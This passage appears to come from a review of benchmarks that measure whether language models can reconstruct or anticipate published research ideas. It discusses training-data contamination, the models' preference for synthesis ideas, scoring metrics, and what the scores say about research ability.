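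Developers don't always state a cutoff. Chen and colleagues found published cutoffs for only three of their seven models. For the other four, they subtracted 116 days from the release date, because that was the shortest gap between cutoff and release among the three. The longest was 384 days, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so an estimate could be wrong by months. Using the shortest gap is cautious because it tends to count too many papers as possibly seen.

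Small errors in the cutoff date matter because authors post papers in bursts. Of the 120 machine learning papers, 44 were public by 31 January 2026 and 67 by 16 February. The burst probably reflects ICML's submission deadline in late January. Moving the cutoff from the first date to the second changes the status of 23 papers, almost a fifth of the set.

A model's release date is a firmer limit, because the model can't have been trained on a paper that appeared after its release unless the developer updated it later.

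### Fixed collections get old

Qiu and colleagues applied their October 2023 threshold to arXiv dates, which removes papers from later conferences that had earlier preprints. The version of GPT-4o they tested came out in November 2024, after six of the eight conferences in their collection had taken place. The threshold therefore prevents leakage only if the model's stated training cutoff is accurate.

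Newer models could have seen these papers in training. Six of the seven models in Reconstruction have cutoffs at least eight months after the last of the conferences where the papers appeared. Liu and colleagues nevertheless built MindFlow's tests on the same 3,495 papers in October 2026, and describe them as coming from conferences "over the past year". They put 70% of the papers in a training set and 30% in a validation set. This keeps them from scoring the controller on papers it trained on, but the underlying language model may still have seen the validation papers in its own training. If it has, the similarity scores of every method that uses it could be too high. A comparison between those methods would be less affected.

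GIANTS has a similar weakness. He-Yueya and colleagues tested GIANTS-4B only on papers later than the examples they trained it on. But they started from Qwen3-4B, which came out in 2025, so that model's training data could include well over a year of test papers. Their preference for cited papers adds to the risk, because cited papers also get more discussion, which gives a model more chances to learn about them.

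The GIANTS scores show little sign that the models recalled the papers. A large model can store more than a small one, so recall should help the Gemini models more than Qwen3-4B. But on general machine learning and AI papers whose input references do not appear in the training set, Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.99 and Qwen3-4B scored 4.88, each with a margin of error of about 0.15. This is weak evidence, because the reference answer may not be the paper's main idea, in which case remembering the abstract might not help. We also can't tell from this comparison whether reinforcement learning taught GIANTS-4B to make better use of what Qwen3-4B already remembered. Scoring GIANTS-4B and Qwen3-4B only on papers that appeared after Qwen3-4B's release would settle that.

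The four models tested in *Sci-Reasoning* could have seen any of the 77 NeurIPS 2025 orals that were public before their training cutoffs. The main text gives neither the cutoffs nor the dates of the papers. The submission deadline was in May 2025, before GPT-5.2's cutoff of 31 August 2025 but after the other three models' stated cutoffs in early 2025.

The ICML orals allow a rough estimate. About 29% of them were public a month before the submission deadline, and 71% nearly two months after it. If the NeurIPS orals appeared on a similar schedule, GPT-5.2 could have seen more than 50 of the 77 in training, and each of the other models perhaps 20 at most. GPT-5.2 still came third, behind two models with much less exposure, so recall probably didn't determine the ranking, although GPT-5.2 might have done worse without it. The posting dates are public, so anyone could replace this estimate with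 a count and compare Hit@10 for papers posted before and after each model's training cutoff.

### Reconstruction before and after March 2026

Chen and colleagues made such a comparison by splitting their 643 papers at 22 March 2026, the estimated training cutoff of Kimi K3 and the latest of the seven models' cutoffs. At least one model could have read 407 of the papers, and if the dates are right, none could have read the other 236. The table gives the Match rates for each group.

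| Model | Cutoff | Machine learning, 85 earlier papers | Machine learning, 35 later papers | Six fields, earlier | Six fields, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31 Jan 2026 | 8.0% | 8.6% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 16 Feb 2026 | 7.7% | 7.3% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 22 Mar 2026 (estimate) | 8.8% | 6.0% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 20 Feb 2026 (estimate) | 6.3% | 9.3% | 10.5% | 7.8% |
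| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 31 Jan 2025 | 5.7% | 6.6% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 Dec 2025 (estimate) | 3.2% | 4.0% | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25 Jan 2026 (estimate) | 3.8% | 6.3% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| Four-model system | (uses the first four) | 24.3% | 19.7% | 39.6% | 31.1% |

In machine learning, five of the seven models did better on the later papers, but there are only 35 of these, so this is weak evidence against recall. The confidence interval for Kimi K3 on all 120 papers was about two points either way. For a difference between groups of 85 and 35 papers, the margin is roughly four points, and no model's two scores differ by that much. If recall had raised a model's score on the earlier papers from 6% to 8%, this test would probably have missed it.

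In the six-field averages, every model did worse on the later papers, and the four-model system scored 8.5 points lower. Recall from training could explain the drop, but so could a difference in difficulty, because the two groups contain different papers. Chen and colleagues warn against reading the gap as a measure of memorization.

Only 33 of the 643 papers were public by Gemini's cutoff, and none of those were in chemistry. Yet its Match rate in chemistry fell from 13.6% on the earlier papers to 7.7% on the later ones, a fall as large as GPT-5.6 Sol Pro's. Gemini can't have seen the earlier chemistry papers in training, so they were probably easier. Averaged over the six fields, Gemini scored 26% higher on the earlier papers than on the later ones, and the four strongest models scored between 24% and 35% higher. Most of the fall therefore seems to be because the earlier papers were easier.

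The physics results fit the recall explanation better. Gemini's gap was only 0.7 points, while Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and GLM-5.2, which could have been trained on most of the earlier physics papers, all had gaps of nearly four points. But Kimi K3 could have been trained on all of them, and its gap was 1.8 points.

Gemini also provides the cleanest evidence that models can recover ideas they haven't read. Google released it on 19 February 2026, more than a month before the split, so this conclusion does not depend on a stated cutoff. On the later machine learning papers, 6.6% of its hypotheses matched (about 12 of 175), and it averaged 7.8% over the six fields. These rates are low, but so are Gemini's rates on the whole collection.

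The four-model system kept most of its lead on the later papers. It averaged 31.1%, about 2.5 times the best single model's 12.4%. Its advantage shrank from 2.5 times to 1.7 times in machine learning and grew to 3.5 times in medicine, but the later group included only 20 medical papers.

Chen and colleagues also point out that a model may have had access to a paper without storing its idea. They cite *How much do language models memorize?*, one of their target papers, which predicts that a model trained on far more text than it can hold retains almost no trace of the average training example. But an ICML oral is not an average example, because websites copy its abstract and other papers describe its method. A model also needs much less storage to remember a paper's gist than its text.

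### One month on either side

PreScience dates papers by their arXiv date, which avoids the delay between preprint and conference. Its test period starts just after GPT-5's cutoff. Ajith and colleagues mark three of their models as having later cutoffs. For these, they compared the average LACER scores for the month before and the month after each model's cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | Month before | Month after |
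|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31 January 2025 | 4.900 | 5.062 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31 May 2025 | 5.054 | 5.008 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 August 2025 | 5.706 | 5.595 |

One model improved after its cutoff and two declined slightly. Ajith and colleagues conclude that any effect is small compared with the differences between models, and the largest decline, 0.11, is much smaller than the 0.93 gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. They give no margins of error for the monthly averages. Their notes on computing costs mention about 5,000 calls per model, which would mean about 400 papers a month and a margin of about 0.2 on each average, so an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily go unnoticed.

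Comparing adjacent months helps because the papers should be about equally difficult. But recall should be weakest for papers from the month before a cutoff, because other researchers have had little time to discuss or cite them. GPT-5.2's training data could include papers from eleven of the twelve test months, while GPT-5's could include none of the test papers. A better test would compare the two models' scores on the oldest test papers. The overall averages hint that recall did not raise scores, since GPT-5.2 scored no higher than GPT-5.

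The scripts that build the collection take only a date range and a list of arXiv categories, so a new version can be limited to papers posted after the latest model's training cutoff.

### Asking models to recite the papers

Another approach is to question the models directly. *AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models propose hypotheses in narrow research areas of computer science, physics, biology, chemistry and medicine. Models with later cutoffs did better, and the team wanted to know whether this was because they had seen the papers behind each area in training.

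The researchers asked 21 models to recite each target paper's background section and reference list. The recited background sections had an average ROUGE-L overlap of 0.014 with the true text, and the researchers report that 91% of the models said they did not know the paper. For reference lists, the overlap was 0.060 and the share of "unknown" responses was 79%. These percentages are probably shares of answers rather than models, since no whole number of models out of 21 gives 79%.

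An overlap of 0.014 is far below the 0.12 or 0.13 that a random paper's abstract scores in PreScience. The overlap is probably this low because most answers contained no recitation, so it adds little to the models' statements that they didn't know the paper. Those statements are some evidence that the models hadn't seen it in training, but a model can fail to recite a paper and still produce its idea when given the right references. Mistral 7B, the oldest model in the test, scored up to 0.17 on reference lists by making them up.

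Two other checks also found no sign of recall. Most of the target papers appeared after the training cutoffs of nearly all the models, and a model's score hardly changed with the time between its cutoff and a paper's publication. Models that could reproduce more of the papers' references and background scored slightly lower (correlation −0.32), but with 21 models this could easily be chance.

These results carry over poorly to reconstruction, because the main score doesn't measure resemblance to a target paper. Three LLM judges rate each hypothesis from 1 to 10 on originality (O), impact (I), feasibility (F), clarity (C) and specificity (S). For each quality, the team drops the highest rating and averages the other two. The score is then

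(2O + 1.5I + F + 0.5C + 0.5S) / 5.5

Before rating originality, the judges see search results of related papers published up to 31 May 2026. A model that recited a target paper would probably lose points, because the search could find the original. Recall would raise a reconstruction score but might lower the originality score, so a flat trend in originality doesn't imply a flat trend in reconstruction.

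Mo and colleagues found that memory can affect the judges. An early version of their scoring gave well-known published ideas an average of 4.78, below the 5.20 average for the models' own ideas. They attribute this partly to the judges recognizing the published ideas and marking them as unoriginal. In the reconstruction benchmarks, the judge only compares two ideas, so recognizing the paper should matter less. It could matter more in Chen and colleagues' tournament, where a model that remembered the target paper might vote for whichever hypothesis resembled it.

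One of their controls would also be useful for reconstruction. They gave models only the name of the discipline and research area, with no references or search tools, and the hypotheses scored about as well as those written from a curated reading list. If a model often matched the target paper without seeing its references, either it would have memorized the paper or the problem would be very predictable. Comparing papers published before and after the training cutoff would help to tell which.

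### What a clean date leaves open

Even if every date were correct and the model had never read the target paper, it could still have encountered the idea in training. Researchers present work at seminars, release code and describe their plans in earlier papers, and two groups often pursue the same idea at the same time. A database search for the target paper's title would miss all of these.

In the example about unanswerable questions, GPT-5 could not have seen the target paper in training. But by its cutoff, researchers had already reported that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. None of the six input references covers that finding, and a model trained on text about it could much more easily propose a direction for unanswerable questions. Most people would count the finding as background knowledge that a human researcher would also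 use. A summary of the authors' talk on the target paper would be different, but a date filter can't distinguish the two cases.

A model trained a year after the target paper may not have seen it in training, but could have seen later papers that build on it and treat its method as standard. The names researchers use for a problem may also have changed in ways that point to the solution. Testing only on papers that appeared after a model's release removes both kinds of leakage, though the test has to be repeated for each new model.

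Besides using dates, researchers could check each paper individually by giving a model its title, asking for its method, and discarding the paper if the answer is right. Titles often reveal the method, so researchers would need to compare the answer with one from an older model that can't have read the paper. This check would catch cases where the model remembers only the gist, which the recitation test can miss. It would also show how many papers each model remembers, so there would be no need to infer contamination from the gap between two groups of different papers.

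## How do the models' ideas differ from the researchers' ideas?

On the machine learning papers in Reconstruction, more than 90% of each model's hypotheses did not match the target paper. The Match rate doesn't show what the models proposed instead.

Ajith and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort 240 low-scoring proposals from PreScience by type of failure. The most common failures were choosing the wrong domain and drifting to a different application. Part of the reason may be that the models were given few references, since a full list often reveals the application. In a test on 984 papers, GPT-5 averaged 5.62 on LACER with about three influential references per paper, and 6.89 with all the references, about 35 per paper.

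### A preference for connecting things

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) used 11,683 published papers to study which kinds of idea models favor, with 5,994 from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and 5,689 from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers all the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model extracted the core idea and rewrote it as a short proposal with a motivation and a method. It also picked out four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to the idea. Each of nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and wrote one new idea in the same two parts.

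For their main comparison, the researchers sorted the ideas by kind and did not use their similarity to the target papers. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave each idea one main label for why it was worth pursuing and one for how it proceeded:

- **Why:** a contradiction, a missing explanation, assumptions that are too narrow, missing evidence, separate work that could be connected (a "bridge"), a risk of failure, or a shortage of resources
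- **How:** synthesis of separate work, extension to broader conditions, making something more robust, formal derivation, systematic measurement, building a tool or system, or optimization

A bridge by synthesis is a proposal to integrate two literatures that are presented as disconnected. GPT-4o's "unified framework" for question answering, from the worked example in the first section, looks like one.

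| | Bridge, published papers | Bridge, nine models | Synthesis, published papers | Synthesis, nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Machine learning | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% | 6.6% | 35.5–59.9% |
| *Nature Communications* | 10.2% | 24.3–54.2% | 3.4% | 8.8–19.5% |

All nine models favored bridges, and the gap was widest in machine learning. This may partly explain why models in Reconstruction had their lowest Match rates there. If the researchers replaced one component of a method but the model proposed merging two methods, the judges would probably reject the proposal. This explanation is a conjecture, because the two studies used different papers and mostly different models.

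### How concentrated are the ideas?

Chen, Zhao and Cohan use normalized entropy to measure how evenly a set of ideas is spread over the labels. If p_c is the share of ideas with label c and there are n labels, then

H = −(1 / log₂ n) × Σ p_c log₂ p_c

With four labels, H is 1 if each label gets 25% of the ideas, 0 if one label gets all of them, and about 0.68 if the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%.

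With the study's seven labels, published papers score 0.93 for motivations and 0.92 for methods. The models score 0.55 to 0.76 for motivations and 0.72 to 0.88 for methods. These lower scores mean the models' ideas are more concentrated, especially in their reasons for doing the research.

Entropy doesn't depend on which labels are most common, so the researchers also report total variation distance, the share of a model's ideas that would need a different label to match the papers' distribution. The lowest distances were 35% for motivations (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 21% for methods (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

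Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that two models' ideas differed more from the papers' ideas when the models reasoned at length before answering. Qwen3-8B's share of bridges rose from 49.7% to 71.1%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 52.2% to 59.1%. Synthesis also became more common in both. It's unclear whether the same would happen with stronger models.

### Can we trust the labels?

Two of the paper's authors checked the labels for 150 papers. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.84 for the motivation labels and 0.81 for the method labels. These figures are probably too high because the authors saw GPT-5.4-mini's label and judged whether it was acceptable, and a plausible label is easy to accept. They had also used the same 150 papers to refine the labels. Asking people to label the ideas from scratch would be a stricter test.

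Still, random labeling errors would not produce a fourfold gap between models and papers. The errors would have to affect the two groups differently, which is possible because the researchers used a different prompt for each. They extracted the human ideas by asking how each paper departed from prior work, but asked the models for a motivation that "should synthesize the research gap". Some of the bridge labels could reflect this difference in the prompts' wording. The researchers could check by putting the models' ideas through the same rewriting step as the papers.

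### Did the prompt ask for synthesis?

The generation prompt also described each model as a scientist "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature", which could easily push a model toward synthesis.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan reran two models on all 11,683 papers with more neutral wording, replacing "synthesizing" with "generating" and "synthesize" with "describe". Qwen3-8B's share of bridges fell from 49.7% to 44.9%, and its share of synthesis methods from 38.7% to 33.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's share of bridges rose from 52.2% to 54.5%, and its share of synthesis methods stayed at 22.5%. So these words explain little of the gap, at least for these two models.

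But the neutral prompt still gave the model several papers at once and asked for "one coherent novel research idea" based only on them. Connecting the papers is an obvious way to do this. The researchers had no such constraint and could start from a failed experiment or frustration with a single paper. A better test would be to ask the model to find and fix a flaw in one of the papers, and see whether its ideas still connected papers as often.

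The researchers also ruled out a lack of detail in the input as the cause. For 1,000 papers, they replaced the abstracts with the model's own summaries of the full texts, and bridges became more common in both models' ideas.

The team also analyzed how the ideas are constructed. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each idea to one sentence, and the team counted the main verbs. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the models' ideas and 2.4% of the papers', while "replace" was the main verb in 0.9% of the models' ideas and 9.1% of the papers'. The papers more often changed one part of an existing method. These analyses don't settle the question about the prompt, because they use ideas that the same two models wrote under the original prompt.

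One analysis fits poorly with this account. If the models were connecting many references, each idea should be about equally similar to several of them. On the team's measure of this evenness, the models scored 0.65 and 0.67, below the papers' 0.72. Perhaps the models join two or three references and ignore the rest. The papers also have an advantage, because the references were chosen to fit their ideas.

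Most of the bridges did more than superficially combine earlier work. GPT-5.4-mini also flagged ideas that were only superficial combinations, and for seven of the nine models it flagged at most 1.2% of each model's ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were slightly more specific than the papers' (2.60 against 2.56 on a scale from 0 to 3), even though 58.7% of its machine learning ideas were bridges.

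### Published papers are a filtered sample

The models submitted their first attempt, while the human ideas in this comparison had already gone through selection and rewriting. Reviewers may also be unimpressed by a paper that only combines existing methods.

We can estimate how strong this filter would have to be to explain the gap. Suppose that 47.1% of researchers' first ideas were bridges, the same share as for the model with the fewest. For only 12.1% of published papers to be bridges, other ideas would have to be about 6.5 times as likely to be published. That difference seems too large for peer review alone, but abandoned projects and reframing could contribute. One could test this by labeling ICLR's rejected submissions in the same way. If bridges were much more common among them than among published papers, the filter would explain part of the gap.

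### A simulated year of research

Ajith and colleagues looked at what happens when a model's ideas become the literature that later ideas build on. They simulated a year of AI research starting on 1 October 2024:

1. For each day, the program draws a number of papers from the real distribution of daily counts, which averages about 250.
2. It assembles a team of authors for each paper and chooses earlier papers for that team to build on.
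3. GPT-5 writes a title and abstract from those earlier papers.
4. The program adds the new papers to the literature, so later papers can build on them.

The team ran the simulation six times, which took about 500,000 calls to GPT-5. For each month, they compared 100 of the simulated papers with their ten nearest neighbors, using a measure based on LACER. They used neighbors from the same month to measure diversity and neighbors from the earlier literature to measure novelty.

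The simulated papers were consistently less diverse than real papers from the same period. They also became less novel over the year when compared with everything that had appeared so far, but this decline largely disappeared when the researchers compared them only with papers from before the simulation. So GPT-5's new papers were increasingly resembling its own earlier ones, rather than returning to old ideas.

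The simulated teams and reference lists were more diverse than the real ones, so Ajith and colleagues attribute the lack of diversity mainly to the step in which the model writes the ideas. But one model with one prompt wrote every simulated paper, while thousands of teams with different interests wrote the real ones. Dividing the papers among several models would test whether relying on a single model causes the problem. Chen, Zhao and Cohan's study suggests that using several models might not help much, since their nine models all leaned in the same direction.

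### Comparing a population of agents with a research field

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' proposals with all the papers the researchers could find that a field published afterwards. It covers four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. For each area, the researchers collected the literature up to the end of 2025, and between 1,136 and 5,188 papers from January to August 2026 for comparison. Each agent had 20 steps to search the older papers and write one proposal. Six models each wrote sets of 300 proposals per area under four conditions, which differed in what the agents knew about the field and about each other's work.

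MATCH-CITE measures whether the proposals cite the same literature as the 2026 papers. The overlap between two documents is the number of references they share divided by the number that appear in either. If a proposal cites 10 papers, a 2026 paper cites 20, and they share 5, the overlap is 5/25, or 0.2. MATCH-CITE averages each proposal's highest overlap with any 2026 paper, then averages each 2026 paper's highest overlap with any proposal. The score is the harmonic mean of the two averages. A set of proposals that cites only a narrow part of the literature will score badly on the second average.

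MATCH-IDEA compares ideas by having a language model summarize each document under five headings: contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A search then finds the five proposals closest to each 2026 paper, and GPT-5.6 Luna judges whether any of them matches the paper under each heading. The score is the weighted share of headings with a match. A heading's weight is −log₂ p, where p is the share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper under that heading, so rarer matches count for more. Among papers on machine learning systems, 28.3% share a problem with another paper and 4.0% share an approach, so the weights of these headings are about 1.8 and 4.6.

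Zhong and colleagues tested the judge on 40 pairs of summaries that three people also judged independently. The judge agreed with the majority decision on 87.5% of pairs for problem and approach, but on only 70% for motivation and 72.5% for research plan.

They also scored the 2026 papers against each other to set a human level. On average, the agents reached about 26% of this level on MATCH-CITE and 18% on MATCH-IDEA. The human level is demanding because someone writing in August 2026 could read papers from January, and research groups often publish several related papers in a year. The human papers also outnumber the 300 proposals, but when the researchers enlarged some of the populations to match the number of papers, the scores rose only a little and then leveled off.

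The agents were much better at finding the field's problems than its solutions. In automated research, when DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agents were each given a topic, their proposals matched the problem in 3.4% of the human papers, compared with 19.1% for the human level. They matched the approach in 0.4%, compared with 4.5% for the human level.

One example concerns mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many specialized subnetworks, or "experts". Loading experts from slow memory causes delays. A 2026 paper retrained the router, the component that chooses the experts, to favor recently used ones. One proposal from Qwen3.8-27B retrained the router, as the paper did. Another left the model unchanged and predicted from the prompt's topic which experts to load in advance. In a second printed example, the proposal that did not match the paper's idea also added components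 around an unchanged network. This resembles the difference between "integrate" and "replace", but two hand-picked cases are weak evidence.

Agents that chose their own topics also repeated each other a lot. On a measure where 100% means that no proposal shares anything with its closest peers, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's proposals on world models scored 19%, and the human papers scored 84%. Assigning each agent a topic raised Gemini's score to 53%. Some of the lack of diversity in PreScience's simulation could therefore come from how the researchers set up the task.

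### Older models matched more ideas

Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose training data ends before 2026, averaged 3.10 on MATCH-IDEA. The four models released in 2026, which might have seen some of the papers, averaged 1.68, so there is no sign that having seen papers helped. Llama 4 Scout scored highest, although human reviewers rated its proposals lowest. Broad proposals might explain this, as they may explain why a small Qwen model beat GPT-4.1 in IdeaForecastBench, but Zhong and colleagues do not measure breadth.

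They also split the papers at March 2026, the training cutoff of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini's raw MATCH-IDEA score was higher on the earlier papers in 13 of the 16 combinations of area and condition, but the human papers also tended to match each other more in that period. Relative to the human level, Gemini's score was higher on the earlier papers in 9 of the 16, about what chance would give. As in PreScience's month-by-month comparison, the earlier papers came out so close to the cutoff that the test could miss a small effect.

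### What reviewers thought of the misses

Eleven experienced reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 38.5 overall and the papers 49.5. The gap was 4 points for presentation and 20 for expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper scored 46.6 on expected success, compared with 54.2 for those with a match. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are mostly weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

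The reviews support this only in part. Reviewers labeled the proposals as AI-generated in 86% of reviews and the papers in 39%, so any prejudice against AI-written work could have lowered the proposals' scores. Reviewers also read each document's abstract. A published paper's abstract usually reports that the method worked, while a proposal can only predict that it will, so the papers had an advantage on expected success. Removing the results from the papers' abstracts would make the comparison fairer.

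## What does the score say about a model's ability to do AI research?

In Reconstruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched some machine learning papers that became public only after its release. These matches are the main reason to take the test seriously, because the model started from earlier literature and reached ideas that specialists had chosen to work on and ICML had picked for oral presentations. Luck probably explains few of the matches, since the judges had strict instructions. One could measure luck by comparing each hypothesis with a different paper from the same subfield and counting how often the judges still find a match.

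Chen and colleagues make fairly modest claims for the score, calling Reconstruction a "controlled stress test of literature understanding" and only a first step towards generating new ideas. There are several objections to treating the score as a measure of research ability, and the task also leaves out most of what researchers do.

### Are the matched ideas obvious?

A reference list can hint at a paper's core idea, but the hints don't seem to make most ideas obvious, since only about 8% of even the best single model's machine learning hypotheses matched the paper's idea. In the tests by Ajith and colleagues, GPT-5's ideas also resembled the target papers more closely than a copied reference did.

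These replies apply to the average paper. The papers that models match may still be those with the most predictable ideas. Chen and colleagues could check this with the data they already have, by counting how many of the seven models matched each paper. If the models mostly matched the same papers, the ideas in those papers were probably easy to see from the references. A predictable idea can still be worth publishing, though, and an assistant that reliably found such ideas would be useful.

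### Good ideas that count as misses

A miss may be an equally good idea, which is why the *Sci-Reasoning* team call their Hit@10 figures conservative.

Suppose a set of references supports ten equally good ideas, one of which became the paper. A perfect researcher who picked one of the ten at random would match the paper 10% of the time, not much more than Claude Opus 4.8's 8.2%. Nobody knows how many good ideas a typical reference list supports, so we can't tell how far 8.2% is from the best possible score.

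There is some evidence that misses are weaker on average. In Zhong and colleagues' study, reviewers rated misses about eight points out of 100 lower than matches on expected success. Models wrote both groups, so bias against AI-written text doesn't explain the difference. But the gap is small enough that many misses could be reasonable ideas.

The problem is worse when comparing models. If researchers tend to publish the most conventional of the ten ideas, a model that always proposes that idea will match more papers than one that spreads its proposals across all ten, even though the second model might be more useful to researchers.

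### Papers tell a tidied story

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished between how a scientist discovers something and how she later justifies it to others. Published papers mostly record the justification, and *Sci-Reasoning* acknowledges that its dataset does too.

In their entry for Andes, a system that paces a chatbot's text for each user, GPT-5 reconstructed the authors' thinking as five tidy steps: existing systems maximize total output, this ignores the user's experience, video streaming already measures that experience, text streaming can borrow the measure, and Andes follows. The authors may have thought of video first and looked for the gap afterwards, but the paper would probably read the same either way.

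The team derived 15 "thinking patterns" from summaries like this one. The most common, found in 24.2% of papers, is "gap-driven reframing", in which researchers find a specific limitation and recast the problem to suit a better method. Introductions conventionally begin by describing a gap in earlier work, so part of this figure may reflect how people write papers rather than how they get ideas.

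This is a minor problem for a match score, because the judge compares only the final ideas, not how the model or the authors reached them. It matters more to anyone who concludes that a high-scoring model reasons as researchers do, or who hopes to teach a model to make discoveries by training it on these narratives.

### A small model wins

The similarity score in GIANTS must depend heavily on something other than research ability. GIANTS-4B scores much higher than Gemini 3 Pro, and even the untrained Qwen3-4B scores slightly higher, but neither is plausibly a better researcher.

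One reply is that this problem is specific to GIANTS, since GPT-5 scored well above two small fine-tuned models in PreScience. The other reply is that a score can be informative until someone trains a model to maximize it. An exam is a weaker measure of a student's ability if the student has practiced on thousands of past questions marked by a similar examiner, as GIANTS-4B did.

The second reply explains GIANTS-4B's lead, but not why Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the untrained model. It also means the scores may become less informative over time, because He-Yueya and colleagues and the *Sci-Reasoning* team have released their data for others to train on. He-Yueya and colleagues recognize that the real test of such models is to use them in research alongside people.

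### Choosing what to build on

In these benchmarks, the model doesn't have to find the papers it should build on. Ajith and colleagues tested that choice separately, by giving systems only the authors' names. PreScience contains about 502,000 papers in total, and the best systems were right with only about one top guess in fifteen. That figure gives no credit for references further down the list, but a second measure, nDCG, does. If rel_i is 1 when the paper at rank i is an influential reference and 0 when it isn't, then

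DCG = Σ rel_i / log₂(i + 1), for ranks 1 to 1,000

and nDCG is this total divided by the total for a perfect ranking. The best score was 0.15. For a target paper with three influential references, a system would get about that by ranking one of them seventh and missing the other two, or by ranking all three at around 510th.

Ranking papers just by how often the team had cited them before scored 0.10, and the best systems did only slightly better.

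In a related task, the system sees a new paper and predicts which earlier papers researchers will build on together with it over the following months. The best system scored 0.38, compared with 0.30 for ranking papers by their similarity to the new paper's references. The two tasks have different numbers of correct answers, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that systems are better at finding a paper to combine with a given one than at choosing which paper to start from.

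### Judging which idea will work

The reconstruction benchmarks give a model five or ten attempts at a paper without requiring it to choose which of its ideas to pursue, a choice that a researcher with one student and a limited budget has to make.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this ability directly. Each question describes a research goal and two methods, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asks which performed better on most of a set of benchmarks. They took the pairs from published papers and had people check 1,585 of them for the test set. Every test pair included at least one method published after June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of GPT-4.1, their main model.

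GPT-4.1 got 51.9% right, even when it could search earlier papers, and OpenAI's o3 did little better. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, which slightly understates the result because they asked each question twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 77%.

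They also recruited 25 researchers in language processing to judge 45 of the harder pairs, with five people on each pair:

| Who judged the 45 pairs | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five researchers | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best researcher on each topic, chosen after scoring | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | 29 | 64.4% |

With 45 pairs, the margin of error on each figure is about 14 points, so the lead over the best researchers means very little. More surprisingly, five specialists voting together did no better than chance, which is a reason not to assume that human experts would do well at reconstruction either.

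Most of these pairs compare methods from the same paper, which is easier to set up than a choice between two untried projects. A second test came closer to that choice, using 35 unpublished projects from a study by Si and colleagues. The fine-tuned system picked the better idea 63.6% of the time.

### Ideas that look good before anyone tries them

The projects came from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), which measured how reviewers' scores for research ideas change once someone carries the ideas out. The study took 24 ideas from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts, and randomly assigned each one to a researcher. The 43 researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on experiments and a short paper, and 58 reviewers then scored the results. Neither group knew where the ideas came from. Other reviewers had scored the ideas alone in an earlier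 study. All scores are out of ten.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before the experiments and lower afterwards. The final gap is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, but the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and that difference is significant on all four measures. Researchers spent an average of 94 hours carrying out each AI idea, compared with 113 for each human idea, which might explain a little of the fall. Reviewers rated the two groups about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

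Si and colleagues let the researchers change experimental details but not the core method. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces this study as one of its cases, reports that an automatic evaluation replaced the planned human one for six AI ideas. Si and colleagues concluded that such changes explain only a small part of the gap. The larger part seems to come from reviewers having to guess whether an idea will work before anyone has tried it, and guessing too generously about the AI ideas. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated, and for the AI ideas' excitement scores the correlation was negative.

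A published idea has already passed the step where many of Claude's ideas failed, so a match is better evidence that an idea works than a high rating from a reviewer. But a match is evidence only about that one idea. The study gives no reason to think that the model's other proposals would work, or that the model could tell which ones would. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, and current models' ideas may work more often.

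### Carrying the idea out

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-Bench*, measured what an agent gains from having the right idea in advance. They took seven research competitions from conferences, such as merging several language models into one or making a model forget part of its training data. The agent had to devise a method and write the code. Zhang and colleagues scored it by how much of the gap it closed between the organizers' baseline and the best human entry:

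score = 100 × (agent − baseline) / (best human − baseline)

The best agent averaged 9.3, counting only its best of eight attempts at each competition. GPT-4o averaged 5.4 on its own and 3.5 when the researchers gave it ideas from top entries or leading papers.

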